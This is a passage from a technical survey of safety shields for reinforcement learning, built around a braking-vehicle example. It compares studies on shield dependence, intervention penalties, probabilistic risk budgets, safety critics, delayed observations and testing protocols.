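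The four shield types combined two ways of finding the safe set with two ways of correcting the action. An explicit shield used a formula for the safe set, while an implicit one simulated a backup controller. A simplex shield switched to the backup controller, and an active set-invariance filter (ASIF) made the smallest change to the action that kept the system safe. The docking tasks used all four types, and the pendulum used only the implicit simplex shield.

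There were five training methods:

- no shield and no safety penalty
- no shield, but a penalty for breaking the safety limit
- a shield without a penalty
- a shield with a penalty for interventions
- a shield with the executed action recorded in place of the proposed one

The table shows how often the PPO agents docked successfully after training with a shield. The last two columns are averages per run for agents that trained with the penalty. A run lasted up to 1,000 steps.

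| Task and shield | Trained without penalty: docked with shield on / off | Trained with penalty: docked with shield on / off | Interventions, shield on | Steps above the speed limit, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit simplex | 85% / 83% | 88% / 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2D, implicit simplex | 92% / 34% | 73% / 46% | 108 | 148 |
| 2D, explicit ASIF | 96% / 23% | 93% / 80% | 199 | 153 |
| 2D, implicit ASIF | 96% / 19% | 95% / 77% | 205 | 156 |
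| 3D, explicit simplex | 60% / 55% | 94% / 93% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3D, implicit simplex | 50% / 44% | 89% / 92% | 0 | 1.2 |
| 3D, explicit ASIF | 68% / 54% | 89% / 89% | 65 | 6.0 |

In the remaining combination, the implicit ASIF in 3D, the agents that trained with the penalty did not improve during training.

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its reward and success rate fall sharply without the shield. They conclude that training with a shield always risks dependence, that a penalty makes it less likely, and that chance also matters, because only some seeds produced dependent agents. The docking rate alone can hide dependence. With the explicit ASIF in 2D, the penalised agents still docked in 80% of runs once the shield was removed, but they broke the speed limit on 153 steps per run.

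The intervention penalty prevented dependence in some rows but not in others, and its size may explain why. Each intervention deducted only 0.001 points, while docking earned 1 point. Breaking the speed limit deducted at least 0.1 points per step, and the training methods with an intervention penalty also included this speeding penalty. With the explicit simplex shield in 2D, agents trained without an intervention penalty averaged −22.5 points over 242 interventions when tested with the shield on. Only the speeding penalty could have produced such a low total, so this shield must have let the craft exceed the limit. An agent trained with the intervention penalty therefore lost at least 0.1 points per speeding step if it relied on this shield, which gave it a good reason to slow down by itself.

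The implicit simplex shield in 2D did hold the limit. Relying on it for 108 steps lost the agent only about 0.1 points in total, and the penalised agents kept relying on it. The other rows fit the same pattern. The study rates the explicit simplex shield as the best for training and attributes this to its late interventions, which leave the agent more room to explore, but the advantage may instead have come from the shield being less strict.

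A difference of 20 points between two training methods in the table could also be luck. The shield type did not affect agents trained without a shield but with the speeding penalty, so the study in effect repeated that setup four times in 2D. Their docking rates without a shield were 68%, 69%, 76% and 93%.

Training without a shield but with the speeding penalty was the best method overall. Agents trained this way exceeded the speed limit on only about one step per run when tested without a shield. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a good reward matters more than safe exploration. This is reasonable advice for a simulator, but these agents broke the limit during training, which a shield is supposed to prevent.

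Recording the executed action worked badly with PPO. Agents trained this way almost never docked, even with the shield on. On the pendulum, they relied on the shield for about 28 of the 200 steps, and without it the pendulum left the safe range after 65 steps on average. The other pendulum agents hardly needed the shield.

The study also concludes that PPO benefits more than SAC from training with a shield, and becomes dependent on it more often. The docking tasks are weak evidence for either claim, because SAC hardly learned to dock under a reward designed with PPO in mind. In 2D it succeeded in at most 6% of runs under any method, so removing the shield could not lower its success rate much.

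### When a penalty for interventions helps

In the running example, the agent that leaves the braking to the shield triggers eight interventions per run. A penalty of 0.01 points for each would lower its total by 0.08 points, the same as arriving 0.08 s later. Such a small difference is hard to detect amid the random variation in training. With a penalty of 1 point, the agent would lose 8 points per run. It could avoid this loss by never braking harder than 2 m/s², which adds only 2.3 s. The best policy under either penalty brakes at the last safe moment without help, but an agent that can't yet brake so precisely may settle for driving slowly.

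Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty helped in their benchmark of two tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) in place despite disturbances. They trained five algorithms with ten seeds each: SAC, continuous and discrete versions of PPO, twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), and deep Q-networks (DQN). All the shields used the same safe set. No shielded agent left it, but the unshielded agents still did occasionally after their rewards had levelled off.

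On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and it intervened much less often than projection. A likely reason is that a random safe action is usually worse than the safe action the agent would have chosen, so requesting an unsafe action tends to reduce the agent's reward, which often isn't the case under projection.

Adding a constant penalty for interventions gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, whether the shield used replacement or projection. The penalised agents received more reward than the average unshielded agent.

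Fulton and colleagues found the opposite. Penalising their agent whenever a shield rejected its action lowered its performance without steering it away from unsafe states. The paper shows this result in a single graph and gives few details of the setup, so it is weaker evidence than the benchmark. The experiments also differ in ways that could explain the disagreement.

One difference is what the agent observes. The benchmark agents received exact positions and speeds, which make it fairly easy to learn where the shield will intervene. Fulton and colleagues' agent learned from images, while a separate program located the important objects for the shield by matching them to stored pictures. The agent had to work out from the pixels why it was losing points, and it could have been penalised for a harmless action if the matching was wrong.

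The size of the penalty may also have differed. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried several sizes with PPO on a task in which a robot drives to the correct button while avoiding moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention did not change how often the shield acted. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent put avoiding the shield ahead of the task and earned far less reward. Two teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions on the same task if one chose a penalty ten times larger than the other's.

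The benchmark tasks are also unusually well suited to a penalty for triggering the shield. The pendulum and the quadrotor earn the most reward at their resting position, in the middle of the safe set, so avoiding the shield and doing the task well require nearly the same behaviour. By contrast, the fastest vehicle drives along the edge of the safe set, where a small error triggers the shield.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of task, using advantage actor-critic (A2C), an on-policy algorithm, and a penalty that grew with the square of the correction's size. The penalty clearly improved the results on a pendulum and a quadrotor, and slightly improved them on a building's heating control. It made them slightly worse on a navigation task where the shortest path ran close to obstacles. The task with the vehicle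 and the line resembles the navigation task, so the benchmark's good results with a penalty may not carry over to braking.

### Action aliasing

Projection also removes information that the agent needs to learn. At 64 m and 16 m/s, the shield turns every request between 1.36 and 2 m/s² into 1.36 m/s². All these requests lead to the same next state and reward, so the agent can't learn from them which are closer to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

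The shield's effect on training depends on where the designer places it in the learning algorithm. In the simpler design, the shield is part of the environment. The agent learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward after requesting action a in state s, and adjusts its policy in the direction that increases Q. All requests above 1.36 m/s² have the same result, so the true Q is flat there and provides no direction for adjusting the policy.

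In the other design, the shield is the last layer of the policy, and the algorithm calculates how the executed action u depends on the request. For the vehicle at 64 m, u = min(a, 1.36). If θ stands for the policy's parameters, the chain rule gives

dQ/dθ = (dQ/du)·(du/da)·(da/dθ).

For any request above 1.36 m/s², du/da is zero, so the product is zero. The agent gets no signal to change its request in this state, even if Q is clearly higher for braking.

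When a system has several controls, the agent loses only part of the learning signal. If the safe actions form a region with a smooth boundary, the agent still learns to move along the boundary but not towards it. At a corner of the region, it loses the signal in more directions.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the highest achievable reward is the same whether the shield is part of the policy or part of the environment. With an algorithm such as A2C, which draws its actions at random and estimates only the value of states, even the training updates are identical. The two designs differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy gives one action per state. For these algorithms, aliasing does more harm when the shield is part of the policy, because du/da is exactly zero. When the shield is part of the environment, the agent's estimate of Q is never perfectly flat, and its errors can by chance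 push the requested action in a useful direction.

The usual remedy is to penalise the size of the correction, for example by w(a − u)², where a is the requested action, u is the action the shield applies and w is a weight. A request for 2 m/s² then loses 0.41w points and a request for 1.5 m/s² only 0.02w, which restores the incentive to request less acceleration. When the shield is part of the environment, the designer subtracts this penalty from the reward.

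When the shield is part of the policy, changing the reward doesn't help, because du/da is still zero. Earlier work therefore added the squared correction directly to the quantity that the policy minimises. This penalty moves the request towards 1.36 m/s² but no further, because the correction is zero there. However, a vehicle that accelerates at 1.36 m/s² must brake fully on the next step, and a request for gentler braking triggers the shield again.

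Markgraf and colleagues propose a second estimator, a "penalty critic", which predicts total future penalties. The agent can then learn to slow down early enough to avoid later corrections.

They tested these remedies with TD3 on the same four tasks, with seven training runs each. Without a remedy, the two designs performed about equally on the pendulum. Treating the shield as part of the environment was clearly better on the other three tasks, because several runs of the other design never converged. Both remedies fixed most of this. On every task, at least one remedy matched or beat the environment design with a penalty. The penalty critic was the better remedy on the pendulum, quadrotor and heating tasks, and the direct correction term was better on navigation.

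Making the shield part of the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, because the algorithm has to differentiate through the projection at every update. For a single vehicle on a line, the derivative is trivial, so most of the extra time would disappear. For more complicated shields, it makes sense to start with the environment design and consider making the shield part of the policy only if the results are poor. The penalty weight has to be chosen carefully in either design. On the pendulum, a large weight in the environment design lowered performance considerably.

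### Catching unsafe actions earlier

Thumm and colleagues reduce interventions without a penalty. Their shield runs at a higher rate than the agent, so it can interrupt an action partway through. If the vehicle's shield ran every 0.05 s, it would let the vehicle at 64 m accelerate fully for another 0.45 s and then brake as hard as possible. This would lose little time but be unpleasant for passengers.

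A check at the start of each action predicts the whole action followed by a safe stop. If the prediction overlaps anywhere an obstacle could be, the system picks a different action before the robot moves. One version, "proactive replacement", tries random actions until one passes. The other, "proactive projection", looks for a safe position close to the one the agent chose. If neither finds a suitable action, the robot carries out a neutral one, such as staying where it is. The fast shield stays on in case this check misses something.

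In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target near a moving person. With only the fast shield, a trained PPO agent triggered an emergency intervention on 2.5% of its steps. Both versions of the early check reduced this to about 0.25%. Replacement had no effect on performance, and projection lowered it slightly. In the button task and a similar navigation task, projection worked much better than replacement, whose random sampling often failed to find a safe action.

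The team also tried constrained learning, with a cost of 1 for each intervention and a PID-controlled multiplier. In the button and navigation tasks, this method earned less reward than proactive projection. With the robot arm, it found no policy that both performed well and avoided interventions, even after extensive tuning.

These figures cover emergency interventions but not the actions that the early check changed. An agent with an emergency intervention rate of 0.25% may request unsafe actions much more often than that, and it still needs the early check after training. The method makes the motion smoother, but this is not evidence that the agent has learned to drive safely.

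### Removing the shield after training

For a train or a car, the obvious choice is to leave the shield on. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to remove it. A very cautious shield may prevent the agent from performing well, which is hard to justify if a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous. A neural network alone is also simpler to verify than one combined with a shield.

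The agents in Carr and colleagues' study can't observe the whole state, and must infer the rest from past observations and actions. The shield tracks every state the system could be in, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. It requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The researchers report that the shield often sped up learning. When they gradually disabled it, the agents learned to imitate it and kept their better performance.

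This is consistent with the dependence that Hamilton and colleagues found, because they switched the shield off only for testing, when the agents could no longer learn. Removing it gradually during training gives the agent time to adapt. In the running example, the designer could switch the shield off in a randomly chosen 1% of training runs and slowly raise this share. With a penalty of 100 points for an overshoot, an agent that never brakes would already lose at least 1 point per run on average, while one that brakes for itself with a safe margin would lose only about 0.4 points. The agent must not be able to observe whether the shield is on, or it could learn to brake only when the shield is off.

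Gradually removing the shield gives up the main benefit of training with one, because the agent will overshoot while it adapts. If the shield is off in 1% of 10,000 training runs, an agent that never learned to brake would overshoot about 100 times. The gradual removal should therefore be done in a simulator. Once the agent can stop there without help, the designer can switch the shield back on for the real vehicle, where the shield should rarely have to intervene.

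## Shielding when the dynamics are random, unknown or delayed

The shields in the earlier sections rely on an action that is certainly safe, usually full braking. On a road that may be icy, there may be no such action. If ice allows only 1 m/s² of braking, a vehicle at 64 m and 16 m/s needs 128 m to stop and has only 36 m left. A worst-case shield would keep the vehicle out of this state by treating every road as icy, but the fastest run would then take 17.3 s instead of 11.8 s. If ice is rare, an operator may prefer to accept a small probability of overshoot, which the shield must then keep within a limit.

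### Risk thresholds

The usual approach, which *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* implements, is to calculate the risk of each action. This is the probability of a violation if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a)·V(s′).

Here P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and V(s′) is the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield allows the actions whose risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action meets the threshold, it allows only the least risky one.

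Suppose the road is dry in 98% of runs, wet in 1.9% and icy in 0.1%. These surfaces limit braking to 5, 4 and 1 m/s², and the vehicle discovers which one it is on only by braking. The table shows the choices at 64 m and 16 m/s. After the first half-second, full braking is always the safest action, so the risk is the probability that the road is too slippery for full braking to stop the vehicle in time.

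| Action for the next 0.5 s | Braking then needed | Risk of overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Brake fully | 3.6 m/s² | 0.1% |
| Brake at 2.5 m/s² | 3.8 m/s² | 0.1% |
| Coast | 4.6 m/s² | 2% |
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² | 2% |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 5.2 m/s² | 100% |

With a threshold of 1%, the shield allows only the two braking actions. With 5%, it also allows coasting and gentle acceleration. With 0.05%, no action meets the threshold, so the shield falls back to the braking actions.

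*Easy-to-Use Shielding* tested thresholds of 1% and 0.1% in a grid world where the agent sometimes slips towards lava. With either threshold, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it fell in throughout training, even after its reward had become reasonable.

### How small risks add up

A threshold limits the risk of each action, but risk can still build up over a run. If an agent takes a new, independent 1% risk of overshooting on each of 24 steps, it overshoots in 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%, of runs. On a road with the same surface throughout, most of the risk comes from a single decision, but separate patches of ice could make the risk build up in this way.

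*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three states. In the first two, the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of failure. In the third, a 10% chance of failure is unavoidable. Taking one risky action raises the total risk to 1 − 0.9² = 19%, which is below a 20% threshold. The shield therefore allows the risky action in the first state and, for the same reason, in the second. An agent that takes both fails in 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of runs, which is above the threshold.

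The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted risk among the steps. In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the agent trains alongside a backup policy that is trained only to avoid violations. At step t, the shield allows an action only if taking it and then following the backup policy would lead to a violation with probability below ε_t. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The step limits ε_t must add up to no more than ε, the limit for the whole run. If ε = 1% is divided equally among 24 steps, each step gets 0.042%. For runs with no fixed end, ε_t can shrink as 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), which gives 61% of ε to the first step (t = 0) and 15% to the second.

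The budget should also cover the backup policy's initial risk. The theorem in *RECREG* requires this risk to be below ε but does not subtract it from the budget. If the brakes failed in 0.9% of runs whatever the agent did, an agent that used the remaining step limits could bring the total close to 1.9%.

Goodall and Belardinelli designed their shield for "regular" safety properties, rules that a finite-state machine can monitor. Such a rule can depend on the past, as in "after passing a warning signal, slow to 10 m/s within 20 steps". The shield adds the machine's state, here a count of the steps since the signal, to the vehicle's state. It then treats breaking the rule like entering any other unsafe state.

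### Guarantees for the whole run

Dividing the risk budget equally among steps wastes much of it, because many steps carry no risk. A better shield would stop only agents whose total risk over the run exceeds the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always stop these agents while leaving every acceptable agent alone.

Suppose the signals send a train to platform A or B with equal probability, and the operator tolerates overshoot in half of all runs. An agent that always overshoots at one platform and never at the other is acceptable. When an agent is about to overshoot at A, the shield cannot observe what it would have done at B. Intervening may therefore interfere with an acceptable agent, but if the shield never intervenes at either platform, an agent that overshoots at both will do so in every run.

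Heck and colleagues therefore propose several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible in situations the run did not reach. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken, weighted by the probability of reaching each decision. This total is 50% at either platform, so the shield permits both overshoots. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the situations the run did not reach, which keeps the total within the limit but makes the shield about as strict in practice as one that allows no avoidable risk.

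In the three-state example with a 20% risk limit, an agent that takes the first risky action half the time adds 4.5 percentage points of risk. The optimistic shield allows this because the limit is 10 points above the unavoidable risk. The pessimistic shield starts from the worst total risk of 27.1%, so it requires the agent to reduce that by 7.1 points first. The agent has reduced it by only 4.05 points, so the shield intervenes.

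A "saturated" shield allows a set of risks fixed in advance, for example overshoot at platform A but not at platform B, and allowing any further risk would break the limit. Heck and colleagues use logs of the agent's choices to build shields that are close to saturated. They can also start without logs and update the shield after each episode. Updating it during an episode would be unsafe, because the shield could then allow overshoot at whichever platform the train happened to reach.

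The table compares three shields on agents that pursue reward without regard to safety. Each cell gives the failure rate and the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Task and limit | Failures without a shield | No avoidable risk | Threshold per step | Updated after each episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit, 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10.0%, 20% |
| Drone delivery, 5% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 0.1%, 21% | 4.9%, 25% |
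| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% |

The per-step threshold either was almost as strict as allowing no risk or had no effect. The shield that updated after each episode used more of the permitted risk without exceeding the limit. It was also fast enough for most control tasks, handling at least 700 decisions per second. But these shields need the exact transition probabilities, which a designer rarely has for a real road.

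### Robust shields from samples

A designer without exact probabilities can estimate them from tests. If the vehicle slips in 1 of 100 tests, the best single estimate is 1%, but the true probability could be several times higher. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each estimate with an interval and design the shield for the worst probabilities within those intervals.

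The intervals come from the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard formula for proportions. Any interval could be wrong, so a model with many intervals needs high confidence in each. With 1,000 unknown transitions, 95% confidence in the whole model requires 99.995% confidence in each interval. The table shows the upper ends of the intervals for a vehicle that slips in 1% of tests.

| Tests | Slips | Upper end, one interval at 95% | Upper end, one of 1,000 intervals |
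|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.4% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The shield tracks a risk budget y, which starts at the limit for the whole run. Before each action, the agent assigns a budget v(s′) to every possible next state. The shield allows the action if

max Σ P(s′|s, a)·v(s′) ≤ y,

where the maximum is over all probabilities P within the intervals. No v(s′) may be lower than the risk that remains from s′ under the safest policy and the worst probabilities.

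For example, suppose slipping makes overshoot certain and the risk of overshoot without a slip is 0.1%. If the slip probability could be as high as 1.8%, the worst-case risk is 1.8% + 98.2% × 0.1%, or 1.9%, which is within a budget of 2%. If it could be as high as 3.0%, the worst-case risk is 3.1%, and the shield blocks the action.

Every policy that this shield allows stays within the limit if all the true probabilities lie within their intervals, which they do with at least the stated confidence. Under some further conditions, the shield also allows a policy nearly as good as the best safe policy on the estimated model. This doesn't contradict the proof by Heck and colleagues, because the agent commits to a division of risk in advance. In the platform example, it could assign a budget of 100% to A and 0% to B, which averages to the permitted 50%.

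The agent has to learn this division as well as the task. Goodall and Belardinelli compared their simpler shield with ProbShield, an earlier method that also assigns risk to next states, on four small tasks with known probabilities. Their shield earned more reward on all four, and both methods met the safety limits within sampling error.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. A shield based on single estimates of the probabilities frequently exceeded the risk limit when samples were few, because small samples can miss rare events. If the true slip rate is 1%, for example, there is a 37% chance of seeing no slips in 100 tests, and such a shield would then use a slip probability of zero. The robust shields stayed within the limit in every setting.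 They earned less reward with few samples, but their reward approached that of a shield with exact probabilities as samples increased. On one Pacman task, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

These tests cannot confirm a strict limit. Each measurement used 15 episodes and three training runs, and even 45 episodes without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of 6%. The proof is stronger evidence, but it requires the designer either to know which transitions are possible or to assume a minimum probability for each. Data alone cannot show that brakes never fail, however many times they have worked.

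Strict limits also require very large samples. One version of *RECREG* estimates the probabilities while the agent trains, and its guarantee applies only after enough visits to every state and action. The number of visits required is proportional to (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is the number of steps needed to detect a danger and ε′ is smaller than the limit per step. With H = 7, a limit of 0.042% per step and 1,000 states, this exceeds 100 billion visits, before constant and logarithmic factors.

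### Safety critics

When there are too many states to count visits to each one, a neural network called a safety critic can instead learn from past runs to estimate the risk of future violations. The shield intervenes when this estimate is too high.

*Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) is an early example. The method's critic predicts a distribution for the worst future violation instead of a single value. During training, a separate shield policy takes over when a chosen high quantile of this distribution indicates a violation. In testing, the system searches between the agent's action and the shield policy's action for a smaller correction than a full switch to the shield policy. Yu and colleagues report far fewer violations during training than with earlier methods, at similar rewards.

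Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained several critics to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay upright for the next H steps. The shield uses an average of the more pessimistic predictions, because a single network can be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. When its actions were noisy or it was suddenly pushed, the robot completed more runs with this shield than with an ordinary PPO agent or a learned barrier function. The advantage over PPO was largest on uneven ground, which the critics had not seen in training.

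A horizon of 25 steps, or 0.5 s, worked best for the robot. Critics with a 50-step horizon were harder to train and often too cautious. For the vehicle and the line, 0.5 s would be far too short, because a full stop from 16.9 m/s takes 3.4 s.

The correction formula also needs care. If a is the slope of the predicted safety with respect to the action, the correction is proportional to

a/(a² + σ²/λ),

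where σ measures the disagreement between the critics and λ is a constant. The shield therefore corrects less when the critics disagree more. If a = 1 and σ²/λ = 1, a shield that would otherwise add 4 m/s² of braking adds only 2 m/s². The pessimistic average partly offsets this, but a braking shield should brake harder when it is unsure.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) combines critics with a latent model, which predicts how a compressed description of the situation will change. The agent adapts to a new task from its recent history, without further training. The shield compares each action's predicted future cost with the remaining cost budget. If the predicted cost exceeds the budget, the shield multiplies the action's probability by e^(−excess).

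This rule can be weak for a vehicle that must not cross a line. If crossing costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, an action that is certain to cross keeps e^(−0.99), or 37%, of its original weight. An agent that, without the shield, would accelerate across the line with probability 90% and brake with probability 10% would still accelerate 77% of the time. Raising the cost of a crossing to 100 and scaling the budget to match would nearly eliminate these crossings. A stricter version of the shield removes actions that exceed the budget.

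Kwon and colleagues tested the softer version on five simulated tasks. In one, where an agent had to find a hidden goal among hidden obstacles, the shield raised average return from 0.62 to 0.9 and lowered cost from 1.66 to 0.87. For a running half-cheetah, the shield lowered cost by 81% but also lowered return by 39%. The latent model's errors were largest on this task, which may have made the shield too restrictive. With the shield, cost mostly stayed within the budget, except when the budget was close to zero.

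### What a proof adds

Kwon and colleagues also prove that the margin between budget and predicted cost can shrink in one step by at most the critic's error plus an amount proportional to the latent model's error. They state that this bound does not certify the safety of the whole system. If the errors came to 0.01 per step, they could add up to 0.24 over 24 steps, far more than a budget of 0.01.

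Without a proof, the designer has to rely on testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a learned shield overshoots in fewer than one run in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without an overshoot. A proof for a shield with a correct model covers every agent, but the tests no longer apply if the agent changes, because the new agent may reach states where the critic is wrong.

A critic is well calibrated if violations follow 1% of the time when it predicts a 1% risk. Near the line between safe and unsafe states, a small calibration error can be serious because the true risk changes abruptly. With brakes of exactly 5 m/s², a vehicle at 16.9 m/s can still stop from 28.6 m but not from 28.5 m.

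Suppose the critic was trained on data from vehicles that could brake at 6 m/s², which need only 23.8 m to stop from this speed. Suppose also that it smooths the boundary, predicting an overshoot risk of 1/(1 + e^(D − 23.8)) at D metres from the line. At 28.5 m, it predicts a risk of 0.9%, although overshoot is already certain. A shield with a 10% threshold would not intervene until 26 m, and the vehicle would cross the line at about 5 m/s.

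Average accuracy would barely show this error. At 16.9 m/s the vehicle covers 8.5 m per step, so the critic might be wrong on only one of the 24 steps in a run and still be 96% accurate. A designer should therefore measure calibration separately for states near the edge of the safe set, with weak brakes as well as normal ones.

### Delayed observations

A shield with an accurate model may still receive old data. If position and speed arrive 0.2 s late, a vehicle moving at a constant 16.9 m/s has travelled another 3.4 m by then. A shield that ignored this delay would start braking too late, and the vehicle would cross the line at 5.8 m/s.

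The shield must instead allow for every state the vehicle could have reached since the last reading. If it has no record of what the vehicle did in those 0.2 s, it must assume full acceleration. The vehicle would then have covered 3.4 m and reached 17.3 m/s, from which it needs another 29.9 m to stop. It would therefore stop 33.4 m from the position in the reading, 4.8 m farther than without a delay.

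A shield that stores its own recent commands needs a much smaller margin. If the vehicle's actual acceleration is always within 0.5 m/s² of the command, its speed after 0.2 s is uncertain by 0.1 m/s and its position by 1 cm, so the extra margin is only about 0.35 m. This margin covers only delayed readings. If the brakes also respond late, the vehicle needs the additional distance described in the section on stopping distance.

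*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano et al., 2023) uses a safety game to account for the delay. The shield stores the actions taken since the last available reading and permits a new action only if it is safe whatever the environment did in the meantime. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the delay, so the algorithm first solves the game without a delay, then adds one step of delay at a time, each time discarding states that are already unsafe.

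When the shield replaces an action, it can choose the replacement that leads to the highest average controllability, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines as the longest delay under which a state still counts as safe. For example, when the shield has no record of recent commands, a reading of 16.9 m/s at 33.4 m from the line has a controllability of 0.2 s. Choosing the action that leads furthest from any unsafe state needs less computation and led to almost as few interventions.

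Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in the driving simulator CARLA with a deliberately reckless driver. In one task, two cars approached an intersection. In the other, a car approached a crosswalk where pedestrians could move 1 m in any direction every 0.5 s. The shields allowed for delays of up to three steps, or 1.5 s.

With longer delays, the shields braked earlier and stayed active for longer. At the intersection, they switched on and off several times in a run because the other car rarely took the worst possible action. There were no collisions in the tested intersection scenarios and no violations at the crosswalk. But rounding errors in the crosswalk model sometimes left the shield with no permitted action, so the guarantee did not fully hold in the simulator. Computing the intersection shield took 13 s for a delay of one step and 167 s for three.

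In these games, a delay of 0.2 s would count as a full step of 0.5 s. If the shield also had no record of recent commands, the extra distance for the vehicle and the line would grow from 4.8 m to 12.2 m. A shorter time step would avoid this, but the game would have more states.

### Choosing a shield

The choice depends mainly on what the designer knows about the machine. The table starts with the strongest knowledge.

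| What is available | Shield to use | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted model without randomness | One-step test or safety game | Every run |
| A trusted model with known probabilities | Risk budget for the whole run | The overshoot rate |
| A model with trusted bounds | Safety game against the worst case | Every run within the bounds |
| Samples only | Robust shield with intervals | The overshoot rate, at a stated confidence |
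| No usable model | Safety critic with a separate fallback | Nothing beyond what tests show |

A bounded model is often the most practical choice for braking. Cano and colleagues give the example of a car between two walls, where a bounded disturbance adds to each move. The disturbance must be smaller than the largest move the controller can make, so that the controller can always counteract it. If the worst-case bounds make the vehicle too slow, the designer can tighten them with measurements taken during the run, as in the adaptive train shield, or accept a risk budget for rare events such as ice.

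A designer who has only samples should first calculate how many tests the intervals require. If the shield will grow as more data arrive, the designer should not use the same data to propose a larger safe set and to approve it. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) collects separate data for each step and accepts the larger set only if it passes the second check. Gaussian-process shields, which a later section compares with constrained learners, also learn from samples but rely on a smoothness assumption.

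Without a usable model, a safety critic can reduce overshoot but should not be the only protection where one overshoot would be catastrophic. A rough lower bound on how hard the vehicle can brake is enough to set a separate speed limit near the line. The critic can then trigger earlier braking on a road that looks slippery, but it should not be able to raise that limit.

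## Testing speed, overshoot and robustness

Every shield needs testing, whether it relies on a proof or on learned estimates, and so does an agent that runs without one.

### A test protocol

A tester can work through these steps in order:

1. Write down the limit, the acceptable overshoot rate and the conditions the system must handle, including starting states, loads, slopes and brake strengths.
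2. Calculate how many test runs that overshoot rate requires.
3. Train every method under comparison with several random seeds, and count the overshoots during training.
4. Freeze each policy so that it stops learning, and test it under conditions that played no part in training it or selecting it.
5. In a simulator, test the same conditions with the shield on and with it off. This shows whether the agent depends on the shield, as some of Hamilton and colleagues' agents did.
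6. Estimate the rate of rare overshoots by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur.
7. Weaken the brakes, add load and disturb the sensors until the system fails.
8. Repeat some of the runs on the real machine, and compare its stopping distances with the simulator's.

For the vehicle and the line, the tester should report seven measures.

| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
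| Arrival time | Average, and the time that 95% of arrivals beat, for runs that stop in the last metre before the line |
| Failures to arrive | Share of runs that stop earlier than that or reach the time limit |
| Overshoot rate | Share of runs that cross the line, with the number of runs |
| Distance past the line | Median and maximum among the runs that cross |
| Speed at the line | Median and maximum among the runs that cross |
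| Intervention rate | Share of steps at which the shield changes the action |
| Violations during training | Number of overshoots for each seed, with the number of training runs |

Average arrival time is hard to interpret without the number of failures to arrive, because the average leaves out every vehicle that stayed parked. The speed at crossing and the stopping distance after it also help to explain an overshoot. For example, a vehicle that crosses at 6 m/s and stops 4.5 m later has braked at 6²/(2·4.5), or 4 m/s², so its brakes were weaker than the 5 m/s² the shield assumed.

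### Two policies that the averages rank wrongly

Suppose a junction begins 5 m past the line. The two policies in the table are invented. Each makes 10,000 test runs, losing one point per second and 100 points per overshoot.

| | Policy A (invented) | Policy B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to stop | 12.0 s | 12.6 s |
| Overshoots | 10, each by 12 m | 60, each by 2.5 m |
| Speed at the line in those runs | 11.0 m/s | 5.0 m/s |
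| Average return | −12.1 | −13.2 |
| Average distance past the line, all runs | 0.012 m | 0.015 m |
| Runs that enter the junction | 10 | 0 |

Policy A has the higher average return, the lower average cost and the lower overshoot rate. But in 10 runs it enters the junction at 8.4 m/s, while policy B always stops before reaching it. An operator who cares mainly about the junction should prefer B, and might well reject both.

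A would have a higher average return than B even if B never overshot, because A's overshoots lower its return by only 0.1 points, while B's slower driving lowers its return by 0.6. For B to have the higher return without ever overshooting, the overshoot penalty would have to exceed 600 points.

### How many runs a claim needs

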